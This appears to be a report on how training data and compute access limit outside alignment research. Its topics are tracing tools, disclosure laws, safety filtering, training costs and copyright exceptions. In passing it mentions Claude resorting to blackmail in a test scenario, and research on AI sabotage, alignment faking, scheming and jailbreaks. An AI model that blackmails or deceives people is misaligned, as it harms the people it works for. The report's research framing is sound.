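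But an open corpus can also produce high scores. Olmo 2 7B, which was trained on far more public text than Tice and colleagues' baseline, scored much higher without any added documents. Much of the higher starting point may therefore come from more training and a better recipe rather than from private data. Anthropic's documents also worked even though its training corpus is private.

Outsiders can't rerun the experiment on OpenAI's corpus, but they could apply OpenAI's recipe to an open one. They would train Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model on the same 340 million added tokens, apply reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and then run the blackmail scenario and other published tests. If good and bad documents again led to much the same behaviour, there would be little reason to attribute OpenAI's result to proprietary text. If the good documents worked much better, the corpus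 would become a more likely explanation, though model size and the details of OpenAI's training could also account for the difference.

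## Which questions need the companies' own data?

No open corpus, however large, can show whether OpenAI's own text weakened the effect of the documents about well-behaved AIs, because the question is about one company's data. Several other questions in alignment research have the same difficulty, though the missing access differs:

| Question | Missing access |
|---|---|
| Which documents gave a deployed model a particular trait? | Searching its training data for likely causes, then altering the data and retraining |
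| Did a company's safety filter remove what the company says it did? | Reading what the filter removed and searching what it kept |
| What do conversations with users add to a model's values? | Knowing whether the company trained on them, then retraining without them |
| What does licensed text add? | Knowing which licensed text went in, then retraining without it |

Anthropic's researchers trace Claude's blackmail partly to its pretraining text. Tice and colleagues could use an open corpus to test whether writing about AIs affects models' behavior in general, but only Anthropic can search Claude's training data for the text that contributed to the blackmail.

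Licensed text is slightly easier to study than user conversations. The Norwegian experiment showed that a group with the publishers' consent can measure how books and newspapers affect its own models, though not how they affected ChatGPT. Nobody can license a commercial chatbot's conversations in the same way. Public collections of chats come mostly from people who knew that researchers might read them, which probably changed what they wrote.

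### How OLMoTrace finds training text

Anyone can at least start on the first question with a fully open model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Ai2 that finds phrases in an Olmo model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the tool searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from pretraining, midtraining and post-training.

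Scanning the whole corpus for every phrase in an answer would take far too long, so Ai2 indexed it in advance with a suffix array. This is a list of every token position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. Passages that begin alike are next to each other in the list, and finding a phrase's place takes only about 42 comparisons because each one halves the part left to search.

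To trace an answer, the software takes the text from the answer's first token onwards and finds where it would fall in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with that text, so a single lookup finds the longest match starting at that token. The software repeats this for every other token in the answer, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't cross a full stop or a line break, so none is longer than a sentence.

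Most of these matches are dull, since phrases such as "on the other hand" appear everywhere. The software therefore scores each match of $n$ tokens by multiplying

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_n),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the share of all training tokens that are the same as $x_i$. A low product means that the match is long, contains rare words, or both. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's speed test, the software keeps the 23 matches with the lowest products. It fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer. All this takes about 4.5 seconds.

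### What a match does not prove

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as evidence that the document caused the answer. In one of their examples, Olmo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found them in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. But this is a well-known line from the first *Hobbit* film, so it probably appeared on many other pages in the training data, and Olmo might have written much the same story without the fan fiction. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the fan fiction from the data and retrain the model.

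The absence of a match proves little, because a model can learn from a document without copying it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but above 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind another method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share. This weakness matters even more for values, because a model that has learned an attitude from its training text will almost always express it in different words.

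*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 in several languages. The answers overlapped little with the training data. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Some of that difference is probably due to length, since a decision takes only a few words. Even so, word-for-word matching gives a researcher almost no evidence of where the decision came from.

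Better methods exist for open models, such as the influence scores and unlearning tests that Matlin and colleagues used on Olmo 3. These methods required both the model's parameters and its training data. Researchers have neither for Claude or GPT, and only the parameters for most open-weight models.

### How much developers disclose

A description of the data would be some help even without the data itself. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, checked how well developers had documented the pretraining of 41 models, or groups of related models, against 24 requirements. Of these, 27 were open-weight and 14 were fully open or close to it. The open-weight models met 5.2 requirements on average and the open ones 16.1. These are some of the requirements, with the number of models that met each:

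| Requirement | Open-weight (27) | Fully open (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of the data processing | 14 | 14 |
| Methods of data processing | 10 | 14 |
| Make-up of the corpus by domain | 0 | 3 |
| Enough information to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

The groups differ partly because a model counted as open only if it came with substantial information about its data. The open-weight column is more informative. Developers of these models usually report the size of the corpus, which is about the least useful fact for someone studying values. They seldom explain fully how they filtered the corpus, and none fully described what kinds of text it contains.

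The scores are a rough guide to what a researcher can do. None of the 41 met the requirement for external data access, although anyone can download the corpora behind Olmo and Pythia. A zero means that the documents fell short of a strict definition, but they may still contain something useful.

Islam and Zaman mainly examined whether documentation improves from one release to the next. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. The score for DeepSeek's models fell from 6 to 3. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed the sources of its training text and each one's share, but no later Llama report in the study has an equivalent list. Meta met the requirement on the use of its own users' data with Llama 2 but not with Llama 3.1. An outsider studying whether conversations affected a model's values may therefore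 be unable to establish whether the developer used any.

Their study leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual index, covers the companies behind them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. Part of the fall comes from stricter criteria for several of the index's 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The new edition also scored some of its 13 companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. The 18-point drop therefore overstates how much any one company's openness declined, but an average of 40 is still low.

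### What the disclosure laws require

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In its template, the Commission asks them to name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, and to state whether they used licensed text or their own users' data. These summaries would answer part of the third and fourth questions in the table above.

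In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found that no leading developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had published the required summary of its training data by 4 March 2026. They assessed five summaries for other models. Only the one for Microsoft's Phi failed, and the one for Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, got top marks throughout. But Apertus is already fully open, so its summary adds little to what researchers could learn from the data.

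The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. It can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But developers send their answers to the regulator, so researchers may never see them.

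California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. Developers can satisfy such a rule with very general wording, and they have a reason to, because in a lawsuit "a vague disclosure is easier to defend than a specific one", as AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* points out.

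Full compliance would help alignment research a little, mainly by helping researchers choose substitute data. Xu and colleagues, for example, had to use open corpora as stand-ins for most of their models' training data. A list of the largest domains would show how good such a stand-in is. It might also reveal that a company had used a lot of text from a forum where people discuss AI risk.

But neither law gives anyone access to the training documents, and a list of domains doesn't show which pages remained after filtering or how often each was used in training. Two companies could list the same thousand websites and still train on very different mixtures of stories about AI. The laws mostly serve copyright owners, who need to know whether a developer used their work, while alignment researchers need to know how training on it affected the model.

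### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Companies sometimes publish the result of a safety filter without releasing what outsiders would need to check it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest.

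The researchers first compared several ways to recognise hazardous text, from a simple search for dangerous names to detailed instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write some by answering harmless science questions for one set and hazardous ones for the other. Sonnet was the best at telling the two sets apart but cost too much to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned, which did nearly as well. They also tried having Sonnet check what the small model flagged. This worked worse than the small model alone, and a model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written.

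With the small model as the filter, accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}\approx 33\%$$

of the model's advantage over guessing. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues chose both the filter and its threshold after seeing how the models performed, which may flatter the result slightly.

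The same calculation for *Deep Ignorance* gives 50% for the weak filter and 42% for the strong one. The tests differed because O'Brien and colleagues studied only biology and dropped questions that models could answer by guesswork. Still, filtering an open corpus seems to have worked at least as well as filtering a private one. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* also describes the two teams' results as similar. The general finding therefore doesn't depend on access to Anthropic's data.

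Questions about the details of a company's experiments and models need its own data. Anthropic's account leaves out the corpus, the exact size of the models and the share of documents removed, all of which O'Brien and colleagues published for their own work. It also doesn't connect the experiment to any released version of Claude, so users can't tell from it whether the Claude they are using ever learned from the hazardous text. They could ask Claude dangerous questions, but a refusal might come from post-training rather than a lack of knowledge.

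Chen and colleagues also suggest a use for filtering that bears more directly on alignment. A developer could remove research papers describing how an AI might scheme, deceive or sabotage, in the hope that the model would be less able or less inclined to do so. Kyle O'Brien had a similar experiment in mind when he was studying how much discussion of AI safety the popular pretraining datasets contain. Outsiders can count such papers in Dolma 3 but not in Claude's corpus, so they wouldn't know if Anthropic had already removed them.

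### Moonshot's hacking filter

Unlike Anthropic's account, Moonshot's includes a comparison for a model that people actually use, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company released in October 2026. Moonshot removed security-related text because it did not want to release "open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Without the cuts, the model solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

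The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The model is still a very capable hacker, since it succeeds about four times out of five on a demanding test. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had three attempts to take control of programs such as the Linux kernel, given the source code and a short hint.

The filter probably did so little for two reasons. Moonshot removed the data only from midtraining and reinforcement learning, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering is much weaker when it starts partway through training. Maier describes the new model as built on K3's base, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Hacking also relies on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

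Outsiders can't tell which reason matters more. Anyone can download the released model and run a different hacking test on it, but the comparison also needs the version without the cuts, which Moonshot hasn't released. Releasing it would defeat the purpose of the filter. Outsiders also can't see what Moonshot counted as security-related, or how much of the effect came from midtraining and how much from reinforcement learning. Researchers could use an open corpus to run a similar experiment on a small model, but a small model can't exploit the Linux kernel even without the filter.

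Most developers publish less than Moonshot did. Reflection, an American company, released a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model called Beam in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has more than 150 pages, but only one paragraph covers the safety filtering of its 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual or otherwise explicit material and sensitive personal details, and plans to look for "individual harms" in future. The paragraph doesn't include how much text Reflection removed. Kenneth Li's 4chan experiments suggest that removing offensive text could make a model harder to steer later, and nobody outside Reflection can test whether that happened to Beam.

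### Why companies keep their data secret

EleutherAI believes that dozens of lawsuits over training data have hardly changed what text companies use, but have made them far less open about it. Meta's record fits this quite well. Its report on the first Llama, in February 2023, listed its sources, including books from the Pile. In July a group of authors sued Meta over their books, and the Llama 2 report, published the same month, didn't list sources. (It was probably mostly written by then, but other authors had already sued OpenAI.) The Llama 3.1 report again gave a lot of detail about how Meta processed its text, but still didn't name the sources. A list of sources is mainly useful to somebody deciding whether to sue. A rival would learn more from the processing than from a list of familiar websites, so if competition were Meta's main worry, one would expect it to hide the processing.

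Lawsuits can't explain all of the secrecy, though. Companies are just as secretive about computing power, which no author can sue over, and in Islam and Zaman's comparisons developers stopped meeting a requirement on computing ten times and began meeting one only six times. The lawsuits also began around the time of ChatGPT's release, which gave the companies much more to compete over. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before authors began suing it over books, it gave competition and safety as its reasons for leaving the model's size, computing power and dataset out of the technical report. Blankvoort and colleagues think developers became secretive both to gain an advantage and to avoid liability.

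Fear of lawsuits is probably the main reason companies don't disclose where their text comes from, and competition is probably the main reason they don't disclose recipes and scale. EleutherAI also reports, second-hand, that lawsuits kept company researchers from publishing. That is harder to assess because nobody can count the papers that companies held back. If the report is right, court rulings that made training on copyrighted text clearly legal would lead companies to publish some of that work, but they would still keep the most valuable results private because of competition.

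EleutherAI also complained in June 2025 that none of the companies warning about their models' knowledge of weapons had disclosed anything about how they filtered their data. Anthropic described its filtering two months later, so the complaint is now slightly overstated. Most of the accounts published since give too little detail for another group to repeat the work.

The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep some of this data secret. A weapons filter is meant to remove documents that would help someone build a weapon, and even O'Brien and colleagues, who released their models, withheld their filtered data. User conversations raise privacy concerns, because people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. A contract with a publisher may also forbid a company to share the text. But these are weak reasons to hide what share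 of a corpus a filter removed, or whether the company trained on conversations.

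## Is data or computing power the tighter limit?

Computing power has been the tighter limit for most of the experiments that independent groups have published. Tice and colleagues downloaded their corpus for free, but each full training run took about 20,000 H100 hours (one chip running for one hour). *ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) gives a list price of $3.95 per H100 hour. At that price, each run would cost about $79,000, about twice as much as at the $2 rate that Ettinger and colleagues used. The main comparison by Tice and colleagues covered four models. One was built on a model that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained. Tice and colleagues trained the other three from scratch, which would cost nearly $240,000 at list price.

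### What a training run costs

*Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining* is a 2026 funding request on Manifund, a website where people raise money for research and charitable projects. The applicants want to apply several post-training methods at five points during pretraining and see when they work best. Their unusually detailed budget totals $772,950, of which $742,500 is for chips. The training text comes from FineWeb and Dolma 3, and storing it for a year would cost about $400. The budget leaves out salaries, so it overstates computing's share of the total cost.

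Most of the chip time goes to finishing pretraining after each intervention. In the larger of the two experiments, the interventions take 1,600 hours and the remaining pretraining takes 160,000. Using one pretraining run instead of two would cut the total cost to about $390,000 but make it harder for the applicants to tell a real effect from chance. In August 2026, the Manifund page showed no bids.

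The budget also gives prices for smaller models, and Ai2 has published training times for its Olmicro models:

| Job | Chip time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teke's Turkish model: 151 million parameters, 13.5 billion tokens | 17 H100 hours | $66 |
| Smallest Olmicro: 275 million parameters, 423 billion tokens | 190 B300 hours | $760 |
| Manifund's smaller model: 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 850 H200 hours | $2,600 |
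| Filtering the corpus for *Deep Ignorance* | 2,880 H100 hours | $11,400 |
| Manifund's larger model: 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 10,000 H200 hours | $30,000 |
| One of Tice and colleagues' models: 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 20,000 H100 hours | $79,000 |
| Largest Olmicro: 2.7 billion parameters, 5.07 trillion tokens | 21,500 B300 hours | $85,000 |

The Manifund rows use the applicants' own price of $3 an hour, and the others use $3.95. The $3.95 price is probably too low for Olmicro, because the B300 is a much newer chip. Ai2 pretrained the smallest Olmicro model in about a day on one machine with eight B300s, and the largest in about a week on 16 such machines. The largest took about 3.6 times as much arithmetic, by the $6ND$ formula, as one of Tice and colleagues' models, in nearly the same number of chip hours.

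Filtering the data for *Deep Ignorance* took about 18% as many chip hours as training a model, which seems surprisingly high given that the classifier used less than 1% of the arithmetic needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues kept 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip hours, while each of their training runs took roughly 15,600. The H100s may have been idle for much of the filtering, because the keyword search ran on ordinary processors. A group on a tight budget could run the search on cheap machines first and rent H100s only for the classifier.

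A project can cost far more than its final run. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work sometimes takes up 82% of a training effort, which would make the total cost more than five times that of the final run. Alignment researchers can avoid much of this exploratory work by reusing a recipe that others have tested. The Manifund applicants allow only 15% extra for restarts, tuning and failed runs.

### What small models can answer

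Even the cheapest models in the table are useful for some alignment questions. Korbak and colleagues used models of only 124 million parameters to compare ways of training on good and bad text. A university could use the smallest Olmicro to study how much text of a given kind it takes to change what a model writes, or whether it matters when in training that text appears. According to Ai2, this model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, so simple tests of knowledge would work too.

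A group can study resistance to jailbreaks with a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At that size, Minder and colleagues found that adding moral reflections from the start of pretraining cut the average success rate of attacks to 1.7%, 63% lower than for an ordinary model. Based on the table, pretraining each model would cost about $2,600. But the benefit of starting early was much greater in their three-billion-parameter models, so a group that could afford only the smaller size might have concluded that timing hardly matters.

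Testing for sabotage or for pretending to be aligned requires larger, more capable models than those Tice and colleagues trained. They chose to train several weak models rather than fewer strong ones so that they could compare more kinds of data.

Small models also give noisy results. Teke trained the same recipe three times, changing only the random seed (which fixes the random choices made during training), and the models scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness. Teke's last fourteen models, which used different recipes, ranged only from 75 to 82, so a single comparison at that size would have meant very little. These were tiny models fine-tuned for chat, though, and Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that pretraining is fairly stable across seeds. Still, three runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model would cost under $8,000, whereas each repeat at the size Tice and colleagues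 used costs another $79,000.

### What academics have to work with

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical researcher could use four chips for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud company. Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long training well-known models would take on such hardware. On four A100s, the chip before the H100, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model would take 18 days and the 6.9-billion-parameter version 170 days. *Deep Ignorance* used the larger design with nearly twice as many tokens, so training one of its models on four A100s would take about ten months.

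More recent evidence suggests that academics have better chips but not many more of them. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four chips. Papers about pretraining used significantly more. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences. Of the 2025 papers that reported a chip count, only 11.7% used nine or more. The median peak speed had risen nearly fourteenfold since 2020, but only to the equivalent of four A100s.

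These figures are probably somewhat low. Only about half of the 2025 papers named both the chip and how many were used, and when Hao and colleagues asked authors, 46% had used more chips than their paper indicated. But both studies include company researchers, who tend to have more chips.

Chen and colleagues found that computing power has little to do with a paper's influence. A tenfold increase was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations. This is encouraging for language research as a whole, since much of it needs no pretraining, but it doesn't help researchers whose questions require training a model from scratch.

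Access to chips also varies widely between universities. Minder and colleagues' work came from a laboratory at EPFL, a Swiss university. EPFL DLAB lists models trained with five recipes at two sizes, and all ten would cost about $160,000 at Manifund's prices. In the United States, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023. It also reports that the National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%, so a grant to pay for chips is harder to get.

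### Donated and public computing

Groups without enough hardware have mostly relied on donors and public supercomputers. Tice and colleagues thank Lindley Lentati, Cambridge Inference and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing. The Bristol centre runs Isambard, the machine that O'Brien and colleagues also used.

British researchers can apply for time on Isambard, but the programmes do not suit alignment pretraining well. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a route open to academics that offers up to 10,000 chip hours over three months. That would cover half of one of Tice and colleagues' runs, or about eleven of the 1.7-billion-parameter models. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists another route, for small and medium-sized organisations, that offers up to 20,000 hours. This would cover one full run, but the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers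 for the UK* describes the route's purpose as developing products.

Larger awards exist, mostly for other subjects. A call that closed in July 2026 offered up to 1.4 million hours, enough for 70 of Tice and colleagues' runs, to projects in areas such as nuclear fusion, materials and medicine. It did not name alignment as a priority. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that start-ups backed by the fund can get up to a million hours on the same machine. An alignment group that needs more than a run or two may therefore do better with a sponsor inside government. Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind Tice and colleagues' paper, had the UK AI Security Institute as its sponsor.

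The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Bruch (2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to make the resource permanent. The award pays for a centre that will coordinate the computing providers, run the website and train users, so it doesn't itself add many chips. Allen and Taufer note that the centre is still working out how the permanent version will operate, and that the award that funds ACCESS, an older programme for sharing academic supercomputers, ends in 2027.

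No public programme comes close to the scale of a commercial model. At the efficiency of Tice and colleagues' runs, $10^{26}$ operations (more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used) would take about 88 million H100 hours. That would occupy all of Isambard's roughly 5,000 chips, which are of the same generation, for two years.

### Whether people are scarcer than chips

Geodesic Research wrote on its Manifund page that "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck." The UK AI Security Institute had given it about $500,000 of H100 time for the first quarter of 2026, enough for six full runs at list price. Geodesic was asking for $450,000 to pay three researchers and an operations manager for six months, so it had a reason to emphasise staffing. It could call staffing the bottleneck only because the institute had already provided the compute.

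Geodesic Research later announced that it was hiring four more technical staff and planned to acquire another computing cluster, so it evidently needed both people and computing power. It is also moving away from full pretraining runs. Adding text late in training lets it start from open-weight models such as a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron, which it considers roughly as capable as o4-mini.

Engineering skill can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Training the one-billion-parameter Pythia model with the standard settings would have taken Khandelwal and colleagues 41 days on four A100s. They cut this to 18 days by finding better software settings, without changing the training recipe. Tice and colleagues avoided much of the engineering by using open-source training software.

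AI assistants may be making this skill less scarce. Teke's report has a single author, who had an AI assistant write and run the training code, and the project cost about $286. But Teke trained the model on one H100 at a time, and keeping hundreds of chips working together for weeks is harder.

An older survey suggests that people and data were scarcer than computing power. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 American AI researchers about what had held back their work. They had abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing power. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire people, while about a fifth would buy computing power and a similar share would collect or clean data.

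This is the best survey evidence that data matters more than computing power, but it applies poorly to pretraining. Gelles and colleagues surveyed researchers before ChatGPT came out, and many respondents worked on robotics or computer vision, where data is often lacking because nobody has collected or labelled it, rather than because a publisher won't license it. Respondents who already used a lot of computing power were more worried about getting enough of it, and anyone who pretrains language models uses a lot.

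### When text is harder to get than chips

Restricted text is arguably the more serious problem. A group can rent chips by the hour from many companies, and a donor can supply them without caring what the group trains. But a newspaper archive has one owner, who can refuse to license it or ask for more than any university could pay.

For an experiment on that archive, the argument is right. A century of the New York Times comes to less than 5 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on all of them once would take about

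$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{9}) \approx 9.6 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, or 4% of one of Tice and colleagues' runs. At the same efficiency and list price, that is about $3,300, and mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text would double it. Amazon reportedly pays the newspaper at least $20 million a year. A university might get far better terms, but the chips would be a minor expense next to almost any licence. The National Library of Norway had both the chips and the publishers' consent, and objections from rights-holders still stopped its researchers from releasing some of their models.

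The tighter limit therefore depends on the experiment. A free licence for every newspaper would hardly have changed Tice and colleagues' comparison, because the documents the team added were written by language models. More chips would have let them repeat their runs and train larger models. A researcher studying how novels or journalism affect a model's values would have little use for more chips without the text.

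## What arrangements could give researchers the missing data?

European law lets a university copy newspapers and novels for research without the publisher's permission, as long as it has lawful access to them. Under most readings, this includes training a model on them, but it doesn't necessarily extend to sharing the text with another group. Most of the alternatives also let researchers train on restricted text but make it hard for anyone else to repeat the experiment.

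### Copyright exceptions for research

Several countries have copyright exceptions for analysing text by computer, usually called text and data mining. This is how four of the rules apply to a group that wants to train a model:

| Rule | Who may copy | May they share the copy? | May they release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | nonprofit research bodies, libraries, museums, archives | only with permission | probably, if it contains none of the works and they don't sell it |
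| UK, section 29A | anyone doing non-commercial research | only with permission | unsettled, with a case on appeal |
| Japan | anyone | probably, for the same kind of analysis | probably, unless it reproduces the works |
| US exemption | researchers at nonprofit universities | no, but researchers elsewhere may log in | depends on fair use |

The research exception in Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive suits an alignment experiment best. *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) defines text and data mining as any automated analysis of digital text that generates information, such as patterns and correlations. Publishers can opt out of the directive's general mining exception but not out of Article 3, and contract terms that forbid the research it allows are unenforceable.

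Wolters Kluwer's *Article 3*, a post on a copyright law blog, applies the rule to each stage of building a model. Collecting the text, preparing it and training on it involve only copying and extraction, which Article 3 covers. Publishing the dataset requires the owners' permission. The exception doesn't cover releasing the model, but doing so infringes nothing as long as the model contains none of the works. On this reading, a university could train one model on a newspaper archive and another on the same archive without its crime reports, then publish both models. It could also keep the archive, because the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)593* allows researchers to retain secure copies to verify results.

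Some people dispute that "mining" includes training a generative model. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training* notes that the EU's AI Act assumes it does, but Axel Voss called the Act's reference to the directive inadequate in a 2025 draft report for a European Parliament committee. In July 2026, ALLEA's *Statement on the Importance of the Text and Data Mining Exception* urged the EU to preserve Article 3, on the grounds that scientific mining is distinct from training generative AI. A pretraining experiment is both, so if legislators wrote that distinction into law, Article 3 could survive without covering this research.

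Researchers also struggle to use the existing exception. ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era*, which draws on interviews with researchers, libraries and publishers, reports confusion about whether a subscription, or even a free web page, counts as lawful access. Some contracts still ban mining, or require researchers to delete datasets they need to reproduce their results. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, argues that the lawful-access condition can make Article 3 unusable. The European Commission is reviewing the directive, and the research alliance EARE has asked it to make the current rules work better instead of proposing new ones.

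Releasing a model also carries some legal risk. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. A university whose model reproduced news articles might face a similar claim.

Britain's exception dates from 2014 and is open to people outside universities if their research is non-commercial. Researchers may not transfer their copies to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission. Copyright law applies where the copying happens, so these rules govern any group that loads text onto Isambard, the Bristol machine that Tice and colleagues used. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a research centre at the University of Glasgow says the exception permits some AI training but "does not cover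 the whole lifecycle of AI models and systems".

British courts have not settled whether a trained model can itself be an infringing copy. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court decided that an image model contained no copies of Getty's pictures, so importing it into Britain did not infringe copyright. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains.

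In March 2026 the UK government gave up its plan for a broad copyright exception with an opt-out and said it would consider alternatives, such as a narrower exception for science and research. This might not help alignment researchers, because the exception the government outlined would not cover training general-purpose models, and base models are general-purpose. By 13 October the government still hadn't said what it would do, as the chair of the culture committee complained in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026).

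Japan's copyright exception covers companies as well as researchers. It allows people to use a work if the purpose isn't for anyone to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments in it, and if the use doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The exception covers other uses besides copying, so one group could probably give another an altered corpus. But official guidance, as the UK government summarises it, excludes datasets sold for analysis and pages behind technical restrictions, including robots.txt. The exception is therefore weakest for licensed archives and blocked news sites, which hold the text researchers are missing.

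US law forbids people to break the digital locks on e-books and films, even for a lawful purpose, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exceptions for three years at a time. One exception lets researchers at nonprofit universities break the locks for text and data mining. Their university must own the works or license them permanently, according to Open Casebook's *Week 11*. Since 2024, a university may also let researchers from other universities use its collection for their own projects over a secure connection, but it may not send them a copy. A nonprofit such as EleutherAI doesn't qualify, because it isn't a university.

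The exemption does not establish that pretraining on the text is legal, because that depends on fair use. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the Copyright Office accepted AI as a tool for analysing a collection but declined to consider using the collection to train generative models. *Restricting Innovation* (Samberg and Hansen, 2024) describes how publishers use contracts to limit AI research on scholarly works. The United States has no general rule like the EU's that cancels such terms.

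The exemption looks safe for now. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the Register of Copyrights announced plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The new term would run until October 2030. In their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), Authors Alliance and Library Copyright Alliance had argued that commercial text-mining products still lack much of the text researchers need.

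### Computing on text that cannot leave

A library that can't hand over its books may still be able to let researchers run software on them. HathiTrust, a partnership of mostly American research libraries, does this with its millions of digitised volumes, many of them still under copyright. Each researcher gets a virtual computer that can connect to the internet, for installing software, or to the books, but not to both at once. Staff check the results before releasing them. Lawyers and librarians call this work "non-consumptive" because software looks for patterns and nobody reads the books for their content. Samberg and Hennesy's *Law and Literacy in Non-Consumptive Text Mining* compares a scholar who reads post-war poems closely with one who runs statistics on their syntax.

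HathiTrust designed the system for that sort of statistical work, and training a language model would require far more powerful chips. The computing requirement is modest if the restricted text comes late in training. At the efficiency of Tice and colleagues' runs, a 6.9-billion-parameter model could train on a century of the New York Times in about a day on one machine with eight H100s. A full pretraining run would take the same machine more than three months.

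Inside such a room, a researcher could filter or relabel the archive and train a model on each version. Another group could repeat the work there if the library kept a fixed copy of the text and admitted both groups on the same terms. This is the best available solution to the sharing problem. Taking a trained model out is harder, because it can memorise passages, and staff can't inspect billions of parameters the way they can inspect a table of word counts. If the model had to stay, researchers could still test it inside and publish the scores.

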